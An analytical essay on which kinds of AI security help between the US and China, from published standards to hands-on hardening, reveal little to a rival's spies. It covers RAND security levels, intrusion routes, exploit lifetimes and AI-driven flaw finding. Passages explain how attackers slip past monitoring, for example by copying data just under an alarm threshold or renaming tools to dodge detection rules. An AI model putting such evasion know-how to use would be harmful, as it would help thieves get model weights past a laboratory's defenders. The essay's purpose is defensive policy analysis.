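# Which forms of AI security assistance reveal little to a rival's intelligence services

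## Why would rival states help each other secure AI, and what forms can the help take?

AI security assistance is anything a state or its firms do to help another state protect its AI systems from theft or misuse. Allies routinely give each other such help. It seems odd between rivals, because each side's intelligence services would like to break into the systems that the help protects. Yet in 2026 the United States and China began to discuss keeping the most powerful AI models away from terrorists and criminals, and neither gave any sign that it would spy less on the other.

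The most important thing to protect is a very large file containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up an AI model and that its developer adjusts in training until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying its weights takes almost none, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own machines can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. A thief avoids these controls and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Open models, whose weights the developer publishes, present the same problem. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that users can modify a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, which makes the original safeguards hard to maintain.

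The worry about non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal gangs and other attackers not working for a government) became concrete in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released to the public. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists might use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch their software. A gang that stole such a model from a laboratory in the United States could use it to attack banks in China, and vice versa, so each state has some interest in how well the other secures its models.

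Each state also has reasons to break through the other's security. Stolen weights would immediately give a government a model that its own developers might need months and a great deal of hardware to match. Its analysts could also study what the rival's model can do. Cruder copying is already happening through distillation attacks, in which a competitor puts large numbers of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. Three major American developers have reported such attacks and the US government has accused China of conducting them, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The same analysis estimates the American lead at months rather than years.

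American developers, however, have more at stake in securing model weights than Chinese developers do, because they have relied more on keeping weights secret. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese developers publish the weights of almost all their models. Anyone can download published weights, so help with securing weights matters only for models that a developer keeps to itself.

How much protection an AI system needs depends on who is trying to break in. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level can probably stop. At SL1 that is an amateur with a few days and perhaps $1,000. At SL2 it is a lone professional looking for easy targets, and at SL3 it is a crime syndicate or a disloyal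 employee. SL4 covers the routine operations of the most capable state hacking agencies, and SL5 covers their top-priority operations, for which RAND imagined around a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

Most terrorists and criminals rank no higher on RAND's scale than the attackers SL3 should stop, while the American and Chinese intelligence services rank at the top. In principle, then, a laboratory could be secure enough to keep out a gang but still be within reach of a foreign intelligence agency. Rivals can consider helping each other only because of this gap. The gap may be shrinking, because the scale ties an attacker's strength largely to staff and money, and a model that finds software flaws by itself gives a small group some of the capability that used to require a large one.

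### The US–China talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing had tried to discuss AI before. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the conversation strayed from AI into politics and trade.

The subject came up again when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for AI. MacCarthy and Schonander quote its purpose as "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Lawder's report for Reuters gives a slightly different purpose, to keep such actors from exploiting the models. The difference matters because the two purposes call for different measures. A criminal can exploit a model through an ordinary paid account,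 and the remedy is better screening of users. Keeping criminals from getting hold of a model requires, among other things, securing its weights.

Bessent doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI, and he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the protocol and rolling them out to the world, so he was not describing an exchange between equals. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, which is looser than a protocol. Neither government seems to have published a protocol since.

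At the same summit, reporters asked Trump whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi. He said that he had, that Xi had talked about American attacks in China, and that "what they do, we do too". CSIS called this a notable concession for a sitting president, since American intelligence agencies routinely describe China as the most active and persistent cyber threat to the country. One Chinese-linked campaign, Salt Typhoon, may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, and another, Volt Typhoon, has penetrated American critical infrastructure. In December 2025 the Trump administration nevertheless paused plans to punish China over Salt Typhoon, because officials feared endangering a wider trade deal. Trump's remark and the pause suggest that his government will not make an end to spying a condition of cooperation, so any security help between the two countries has to make sense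 while the spying continues.

Over the summer, analysts disagreed about how much the new dialogue could achieve. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped it might define red lines on several dangers, including model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, thought this was more than anyone could reasonably expect. They wanted a regular exchange of technical practice in which neither side makes its own conduct conditional on the other's. Their agenda is mostly about testing models for dangerous abilities before release and reducing the risks the tests reveal, but it also includes some security work. They suggest sharing techniques that keep models within safe environments and "harden attack surfaces" (the points where an intruder could get in). They also suggest discussing how to make open-source models more secure, which they consider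 an unsolved technical problem.

The September talks settled on a still narrower form of cooperation. On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, and the two sides kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Economic officials also discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). China's commerce ministry counted a session within that month's trade consultations as the first dialogue on AI between the two countries (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

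Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. The one AI item in the Chinese list of outcomes, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a China–US AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things, using its preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. (The later discussion of sharing incident lessons covers how such a channel might work.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the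 summit as a whole. Xinhua's list does not include the protocol that Bessent had promised in May or mention the theft of models.

"Best practices" came up again in a speech Bessent gave on 10 November, this time for a different purpose. He said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Testing shows what a model can do but doesn't protect it from theft.

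Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general, and Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. On television the next day, Bessent described the outcome on AI as an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how that will work in practice. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the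 leaders agreed on minimum guardrails for managing AI safety, but neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks support this, so it deserves little weight.

Neither official account of Shenzhen mentions an exchange of security practices. The two governments do not seem to have issued a joint text, and it is unclear whether the November round of the AI Dialogue took place. For now, the main basis for thinking that Washington and Beijing might help each other keep models away from non-state actors is what Bessent said in May. The incident channel is the closest thing to such help that both governments have agreed to.

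The United States and China continued to compete. In the week of the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five forms of help and two costs

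No agreed text defines security help. How much help reveals depends largely on the kind of knowledge shared. Generic knowledge, such as the need to encrypt the weights, limit access to a few people and log every attempt to copy them, applies to any well-run site. Site-specific knowledge covers how a particular system is built, configured, staffed and monitored, which is the information an attacker would want first. Help can take at least five forms, and each usually brings the helper closer to the protected system than the one before.

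Published standards describe what a secure developer should do, and anyone can read them. RAND's five security levels are an example from AI. A security manager in Hangzhou can download the report and work through it without RAND finding out.

Training means teaching the other side's security staff, in a classroom or through exercises. An AI example, so far hypothetical, would be a course where American instructors teach staff at Chinese laboratories to notice an employee secretly copying model weights. Training brings people from both sides together, so they also learn things about each other that the course doesn't cover.

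Sharing incident lessons means telling a rival about a real attack or failure and what the defenders learned from it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what CSIS describes as the first documented espionage campaign that AI carried out largely on its own. The campaign targeted 30 organisations and broke into several. Anthropic attributed it to actors affiliated with China and published the account for everyone's benefit, so the attackers presumably read it too.

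In a joint audit, people or instruments that both states accept check whether a site meets a stated requirement. In a hypothetical AI example, a mixed team might visit one data centre in each country and report whether the model weights there are protected at SL3. The auditors need to see enough to be sure, and what they see may also help someone steal the weights.

Hands-on hardening is the most involved form of help. The helper finds flaws in a specific system and changes the system to make it harder to break into. Anthropic's Project Glasswing does this with its Mythos model. By July 2026 the project was helping about 150 organisations in 15 countries harden their systems against attacks that Mythos had made possible, though these were software users in general, not only AI developers. It included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese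 think tank's request for access to the model. Triolo called such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

These forms of help can be compared by two drawbacks, exposure and lost access. Exposure is what an act of help lets the other side learn about one's defences, weaknesses, staff or intelligence sources. Lost access is the spying a state gives up because its help closes a way into the rival's systems. Suppose an American team warns a Chinese laboratory about a flaw in the software its engineers use to log in from home. The warning exposes both sides, because the laboratory learns that the Americans knew of the flaw, and may guess how they knew, while the Americans learn which software the laboratory runs, if they did not already know. Once the laboratory repairs the flaw, any American agency that was using it to read the laboratory's files loses that access and has to find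 another way in. The size of this loss depends on how many other ways in the agency has, which outsiders can measure only roughly.

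## What does security help cost the spies on each side?

Security help harms an intelligence service only if it changes what the service can access or what its rival knows. If American experts describe a defence that Chinese spies studied years ago, they reveal nothing new, and if they repair a flaw that no American agency was using, American spies lose no access. The harm therefore depends on what each service already knew and could access, which is usually uncertain because intelligence services hide it.

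### Four things that help can expose

Security assistance can expose the defences of both the helper and the recipient, the helper's intelligence sources and methods, and the people who take part.

Security advice reveals the helper's own defences because advisers tend to recommend what they do themselves. Suppose American engineers recommend that a Chinese laboratory keep its encryption keys in a particular make of tamper-resistant device. Chinese intelligence can guess that American laboratories use the same make, and can buy one to practise on. Often it will already have known, since suppliers advertise their customers and job advertisements list the products that applicants should know. The damaging details are specific to each site, such as how large a file transfer has to be before someone investigates. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall,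 Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers must keep their particular measures for protecting weights confidential, but that rivals could still work on common technical frameworks.

The recipient's defences are at risk whenever the helper gets close to them. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors in a data centre could learn a good deal about the hardware and its weaknesses. Inspectors could also notice which security systems the site uses. A helper with access to the systems could increase its spying access by planting a backdoor, a hidden way in for later use. How much a visit adds depends on how well the helper's spies have done so far. They gain little from a tour of the building if they already read the laboratory's internal email, but the tour may be the best look they ever get if they have failed for years to get in.

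Exposing sources and methods usually does the most damage, because the rival almost certainly did not know about them. Suppose an American agency warns Beijing that a gang plans to bribe an employee of a laboratory in Shanghai. Chinese investigators will ask how the Americans found out. If the gang discussed the plan in only a few places, the investigators may be able to trace the warning to an informant or a tapped line, and the gang may do the same if word of the warning leaks.

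A government can reduce this risk by sharing its conclusion and withholding the evidence. National Intelligence University (2024), part of the US intelligence community, says the American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 gave detailed information while still protecting sources and methods. Outsiders can't check this claim, because Russia would be unlikely to announce that it had traced a source. Secrets also tend to come out sooner than they used to, according to a 2015 article by the law professor Peter Swire in Just Security. A government loses somewhat less by using a source for a warning if that source would probably come to light within a few years anyway.

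Each side learns the names, faces and specialities of the other's participants. Its intelligence service can then follow them, hack their phones or try to recruit them. This risk is smallest for well-known researchers. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese and American researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Many of them have therefore already met. The engineers who run a laboratory's defences publish less, so a list of their names would be more useful to a spy.

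### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, also gives a general account of what defenders should reveal and what they should hide. While working on encryption and government computer security in the Clinton White House, he met two opposed slogans. Computer-security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", because outsiders who examine a design help to improve it. Soldiers say that "loose lips sink ships". Swire reconciles the two by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them to the problem.

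Swire's open-source case is a disclosure that helps defenders a lot and attackers little. An AI example would be a good design for encrypting model weights, which stays safe even if attackers know how it works, as long as they don't have the keys. In his military case, disclosure helps attackers but not defenders. A data centre's floor plan and guard rota, for example, would help a burglar a great deal but would be no use to defenders elsewhere. His third case, information sharing, helps both sides a lot, as when the FBI and the CIA share intelligence. A warning about an unrepaired flaw in popular software is similar, because some recipients will repair the flaw and others may exploit it. In the last case, the public domain, the information is already so widely known that disclosing it again makes little difference to anyone.

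A disclosure's place among these cases depends partly on how often attackers can try. An early draft of Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) describes a householder who hides a pit under leaves on the path to his house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives, he will step around the pit next time and can tell his friends where it is. The secret therefore protects the house much less against repeated attacks than against the first. The householder can restore the surprise by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random.

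Attackers can repeatedly attack firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods. They can obtain the same product, practise on it in private and share what they learn. A laboratory that uses a commercial firewall therefore gains little by hiding the brand. It gains more by hiding which file transfers set off an alarm, because a thief who triggers it may not get a second chance.

Surveillance is different because attackers learn so little from it. An intruder can walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it, unless the owner publishes the pictures. A warning based on an intelligence source is like a published picture, because it can reveal that the source exists. This is one reason sources and methods deserve more protection than most facts about firewalls.

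The model uses only "high" and "low", not numbers, and one of its inputs is hard to judge. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that defenders often can't tell how much an attacker learns from each attempt, and that they make bad decisions when they guess too low. Swire agreed that the estimate is often difficult. In the mailing-list thread that includes Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Barry Fitzgerald objected that Swire exaggerated the conflict between the open-source and military camps. He wrote that open-source programmers want people to see the code of programs they receive but have never asked anyone to publish private modifications, and that the military uses plenty of public technology. If Fitzgerald is right, the two camps already agree on something close to the distinction between generic and site-specific knowledge.

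Rival states don't fit the model neatly, because the state offering help is also one of the attackers. American security officials would like a Chinese laboratory to keep gangs out, but the laboratory also has to worry about American spies. Swire's later paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), comes closer to this situation by separating an organisation's security motive for disclosing something from its competitive motive. A software company might keep quiet about a technique that would make everyone safer because a competitor would profit from it. For a state, losing intelligence access is much the same kind of competitive loss, and it can outweigh a real gain in security.

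Intelligence agencies may also overestimate how much they would lose by allowing security help. Swire argued in the 2001 draft that government bodies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no market test. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel write that counterterrorism officials have similarly tended to treat any information that could help terrorists as too dangerous to share. Shapiro and Siegel think this has led governments to withhold too much. An agency's judgment that a form of help would expose too much therefore deserves some scepticism, although outsiders rarely have the facts to overrule it.

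*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on the misuse of AI research, warns, however, that people debating whether to publish such research have borrowed too freely from computer security. In computer security, disclosing a flaw often favours the defence because someone can repair it. There may be no comparable remedy for the misuse of some AI research. The warning applies less to protecting weights, which is mostly ordinary computer security.

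### Ways into a laboratory

How much access an intelligence service loses depends on how many ways it has into a laboratory. It can use a known software flaw that the laboratory has not yet repaired, or an undisclosed one, often called a zero-day, for which no repair exists. It can look for weak configurations, such as an administrator's account with a guessable password. It can also bribe, threaten or trick an employee, tamper with a supplier's product before it arrives, or break into the building.

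A criminal gang can usually exploit known flaws and weak configuration, because the tools are cheap and the work is much the same from one target to the next. Some gangs also buy undisclosed flaws or bribe insiders. An intelligence service can do all of this on a larger scale and doesn't need to make a profit. It can pay specialists to study one target for years, place an agent in a job and wait, or order a company its government controls to cooperate.

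An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that a laboratory has five possible ways in, that an attacker has a 30% chance of success with each one it tries, and that failure on one does not change the odds on the others. Any attacker can use two of them, known flaws and weak configuration. Only the intelligence service can use the other three, which are undisclosed flaws, insiders and suppliers.

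An attacker gets in unless every attempt fails. The gang has two routes, so its chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The service has five, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Suppose foreign advice leads the laboratory to repair its known flaws and fix its configuration so well that neither of the gang's routes works. The gang's chance drops to zero, but the service still has three routes and a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

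On these assumptions, the advice keeps the gang out and cuts the service's chance of getting in by about a fifth. The service may also be able to try again. If the 30% covers one year's work and each year's attempts are independent of the last, a service with three routes has a 96% chance of getting in at least once in three years, compared with more than 99% for a service with all five. In that case, much of the advice's effect on a patient service would be to delay it.

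The result changes if the service's special routes work less well than in the example. A service that relied entirely on the two common routes would drop from 51% to zero along with the gang. A service that can try insiders, suppliers and undisclosed flaws but rarely succeeds with them would fall between that case and the example.

| What changes | Gang's chance of getting in | Service's chance of getting in |
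|---|---|---|
| The laboratory closes the two common routes, and the service's other three work 30% of the time each | 51% → 0% | 83% → 66% |
| The laboratory closes the two common routes, and the service's other three work only 5% of the time each | 51% → 0% | 58% → 14% |
| The laboratory closes the two common routes, and the service has no others | 51% → 0% | 51% → 0% |
| Better monitoring inside the laboratory halves the chance on all five routes | 51% → 28% | 83% → 56% |

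The last row covers a different sort of improvement, monitoring inside the network. An intruder who gets in still has to find the weights and copy them out, and monitoring can catch him at that stage however he got in. In the example, it lowers the intelligence service's chance of success by more percentage points than the gang's, and the gang still has a 28% chance. A state that wants to stop criminals and keep spying would therefore rather help its rival close the common entrances than help it monitor its network, even though a good security engineer would want both.

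Real routes are not fully independent either. One alert security team may block several of them in the same week, and an insider can make an undisclosed flaw much easier to use.

### How much do state hackers rely on ordinary weaknesses?

The best public testimony comes from Rob Joyce, who became head of Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in 2013. While still in that job, Joyce (2016) described what most frustrates people trying to break into a network in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, a talk at the USENIX Enigma conference. Zetter (2016), in *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How to Keep Him Out of Your System*, noted the irony of his telling security professionals how to defeat his own staff.

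Most of Joyce's advice was basic. Defenders should know exactly what is on their network, install patches promptly, limit what each account can do, divide the network into separate parts and have someone read the logs. He also said that state hackers use undisclosed flaws less often than people think, because with persistence they can usually find an easier and less risky way into a large corporate network.

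If the NSA got into most places through ordinary weaknesses, as Joyce's remark suggests, its position was closer to the third row of the table than the first, and a course in basic security for Chinese laboratories could have closed off much of its access. But a service that can choose will use the easiest route first. Joyce's remark is therefore evidence of which routes his unit preferred against typical targets, and much weaker evidence of what it could do against a valuable target that had closed them.

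RAND research suggests that such a service would change its methods. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) reports that attackers use undisclosed flaws against organisations that patch their software promptly, while known flaws are enough against those that don't. If a laboratory starts patching promptly, the service has to use a scarcer tool and risks losing it if someone notices. This is a real setback, though well short of being locked out.

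In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, Schneier lists the six phases of an intrusion that Joyce described: reconnaissance, first entry, securing a lasting foothold, installing tools, moving through the network, and collecting and removing data. Prompt repairs mainly hinder the first entry. Dividing up the network and reading the logs hinder the later phases, in which spies and criminals have to do much the same things, so this part of Joyce's advice probably hinders a state service more than prompt repairs do.

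Schneier found nothing very surprising in the talk and wondered why the NSA had put Joyce on stage. The session went on YouTube, where, as eWeek's *NSA Gives Advice on Defending Against Nation State Attackers* noted, anyone with an internet connection could watch it, so the NSA evidently accepted that foreign targets would hear the advice. The agency also protects American government networks, which gives it a motive to improve defences, and it may have expected many of its foreign targets to ignore the advice, as they had ignored similar advice before.

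### How long did undisclosed flaws last?

If common weaknesses disappear, an intelligence service needs undisclosed flaws, so how much it loses by helping depends on how long those flaws last and how easily it can replace them. For years outsiders had almost no data on either question. Ablon and Bogart obtained rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, covering 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown.

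An exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Nothing about a flaw reliably indicated whether it would last long. After finding a usable flaw, the researchers behind the collection took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of undisclosed flaws within a year. On these figures, a service that told a rival about an undisclosed flaw gave up a lot, because it might otherwise have used the flaw for years.

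Other evidence suggests that exploits have shorter lives. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the average closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Brown gave no dataset, but he was speaking from experience in the market, and his customers included law enforcement. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that RAND's collection was small and perhaps unusual, and that it showed only how often flaws became public. A rival's intelligence service that finds the same flaw will normally keep it secret, so RAND's figures can't include those discoveries.

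This gap is important for rivals. Ablon and Bogart describe an argument that if two governments know of the same flaws, neither has much reason to keep them secret. Suppose American and Chinese services both know of a flaw in software that laboratories in both countries use. If the Americans disclose it and everyone repairs it, the Americans lose a way into Chinese laboratories, but the Chinese also lose a way into American ones. Only people who have seen both stockpiles could say how often the two sides hold the same flaw.

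### What AI flaw-finding has changed

The RAND figures come from a time when skilled people found flaws by hand. By 2026 AI models were doing much of that work. Anthropic reported on its Project Glasswing page that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system, and that many of the flaws were critical. In November the security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws that Mythos had found in one open-source project during a six-hour run, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of them would let an attacker run code on a machine without logging in.

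Mythos also worked on well-defended systems. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the NSA's chief as saying that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that the government's own team ran the test, and the testers may have started with access that a foreign spy would lack. Even so, the result suggests that an intelligence service with such a model would find many more ways into a typical laboratory than the five in the example.

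Undisclosed flaws should now stay secret for less time, because more people can find them. Nobody seems to have repeated the RAND study with 2026 data, so the size of the change is unknown. A service that discloses a flaw gives up only the time for which the flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. That loss is much smaller if another team's model will probably find the flaw within months than if it would have stayed secret for seven years. The services of two rival states are also more likely to hold the same flaws if both run capable models on the same code. And a service that loses a flaw can look for a replacement in hours, at least while the software it wants to attack still has flaws to find. A service therefore gives up less than it used to when it warns a foreign laboratory or software firm about a flaw.

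The same models help criminals, though, and as gangs become more capable, stopping them takes more thorough security help, which also lowers the spies' chance of getting in. Suppose the gang in the example gets a model that finds undisclosed flaws. It now has three routes and a 66% chance of getting in. Good basic security closes two of them and leaves the gang with a 30% chance. To keep it out entirely, the laboratory would also have to remove the flaws that such a model can find. The intelligence service would then be left with insiders and suppliers, and its chance would be 51%, down from 83%.

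Publishing repairs has also become riskier. Programmers used to be able to hide a security repair in a large batch of unrelated changes, and few attackers would read thousands of lines to find it. PentesterLab (2026), a training company, explained that this worked because human attention is limited. A model can read all the changes, so anyone who publishes a repair may be showing attackers where the flaw is, and laboratories are exposed until they install the repair. In Swire's terms, publishing a repair has moved from the open-source case towards information sharing, since attackers now gain more from it.

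How these changes affect each state depends on who has the best models and is allowed to use them. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reports a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that advanced AI could speed up both attack and defence. American spies will not necessarily benefit first, because White House restrictions cut off parts of the NSA from a newer version of Mythos in June 2026. An agency without such a model will take longer to replace any access to a rival's systems that it gives up, so it has more reason to object to helping the rival at all.

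## How much do openly published standards give away?

Published standards reveal less than any other form of security help because they aren't written for a particular site. The advice to encrypt model weights and let nobody copy them without a second person present is sound in both San Francisco and Hangzhou, and it doesn't describe the defenses in either place. The two sides never have to meet, and a laboratory can quietly follow a standard without revealing which protections it used to lack. Once a text is online, it belongs to what Swire calls the public domain, so pointing a rival to it gives away almost nothing.

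Publishing a text for the first time can still reveal something, because readers of any security advice will guess that its authors follow it. Whether that guess helps an attacker depends on which protections still work after he has read about them.

### What an attacker can safely know

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Armies lose manuals and machines, and a new key is much easier to hand out than a new machine. Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a thief who steals an encrypted file of weights and knows which method the laboratory used still can't open it without the key.

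The principle also holds for some protections that don't involve ciphers. An employee who knows that two people must approve every copy of the weights still needs an accomplice to steal them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the isolated machines that work directly with the weights. If, to use invented numbers, the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is ten kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than six years of continuous transmission, whether or not the thief knows about the limit.

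Publishing an alarm threshold, by contrast, helps a thief. Suppose an alarm goes off when one account copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day. A thief who knows the figure can take 49 gigabytes a day and have the whole file in six weeks without setting off the alarm. Without the figure, the thief has to guess and risk being caught. A threshold can't be made as hard to guess as a cipher key, because only a few values are practical. If the laboratory sets it too low, ordinary work triggers the alarm all day.

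Detection rules have the same weakness. If a monitoring system looks for a hacking tool by its file name, an intruder who has read the rule will rename the file. Site layouts are worse to reveal, because a laboratory can change a rule in an afternoon but can't easily move a loading dock that its cameras don't cover. A laboratory can publish its encryption method and its two-person rule with little risk, but should keep its thresholds, detection rules and floor plans secret.

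NIST, the US government's standards institute, already separates generic from site-specific knowledge in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security controls, by leaving many blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires an organisation to list the programs that may run on a system, block all others and review the list at regular intervals. The public text leaves the list and the interval blank. A completed version would be far more useful to an intruder, who could look for flaws in the listed programs.

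Thiergart and colleagues build their standard on this catalogue and add some of the details it leaves out. For instance, they specify interlocking double doors at every entrance to the most sensitive areas. But they let each organisation choose its own thresholds for detecting malicious data, and they put the triggers for investigating employees in a separate document.

### What anyone could read by late 2026

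Much detailed advice was already public by late 2026. The 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues sets out the five security levels and catalogues the ways to steal weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says on its page *Securing AI Model Weights* that the report identifies 38 distinct attack routes and estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. A security manager can use these estimates to decide what to fix first.

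RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same method to the know-how behind AI models and lists 44 attack routes in nine categories. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it doesn't sit in one file, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND says the measures at its lower levels are close to good industry practice, and that most leading developers may already follow them. If so, a foreign intelligence service learns very little about American laboratories from this part of the report, because it would already have assumed that they take these measures.

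The SL5 standard, written by members of the SL5 Task Force, goes into more detail. The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025, and its technical side includes about 100 people from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of the standard, from March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare. It calls for a network with no outside connections, in windowless rooms that block radio signals, with at least two authorised people present at all times. Data travelling between sites has to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data.

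An architect could start work from this description, and it would serve just as well in China. A standard for stopping gangs would hardly hinder American spies, but Thiergart and colleagues set out to stop intelligence services, so a Chinese laboratory that met their standard would shut out the Americans along with everyone else. The Americans would lose access slowly, because the laboratory would have to put up special buildings and obtain chips with security features that, according to the draft, current commercial chips don't fully provide. Even so, a government that wants to keep criminals out of a rival's laboratories without shutting out its own spies would do better to promote measures at about SL3.

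American government standards written specifically for AI are less complete. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt the catalogue to five uses of AI, with one set of controls for developers. ("Super intelligence" replaced "AI" in the title in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to change their wording.) So far the project's page offers a concept paper and an annotated outline for one of the other uses. In August 2026, NIST also released a draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and recommends basic protections. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the draft responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres.

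Other governments and standards bodies have also published guidance and standards. In 2024, the NSA and its Five Eyes partners issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely. ETSI, a European standards body, has published baseline security requirements for AI. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and updated it the following year. The first version already listed the theft of a model's parameters, or weights, among the risks.

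Chinese and Western texts often have similar aims but differ in how much they specify. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents in the original languages and found strong agreement on requirements including transparency towards users. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats transparency as a foundation for accountability and defines it as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to users. TC260-003, a Chinese standard for generative AI services, specifies certain background information about the model that a provider has to disclose. An inspector could check the Chinese requirement item by item, which would be harder with the American text because a company could follow it in many ways.

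Telling users more about a model doesn't protect its weights, so this comparison is only indirect evidence about security standards. However, Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier research by Giardini and Fritz that found meaningful alignment between American and Chinese cybersecurity requirements. Siddiqui and colleagues based their own comparison entirely on documents, so they didn't need access to a laboratory in either country.

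### How the United States told the Soviet Union about coded locks

The closest precedent for helping a rival through publication comes from nuclear weapons. Between 1961 and 1963 the United States publicised the idea of the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it.

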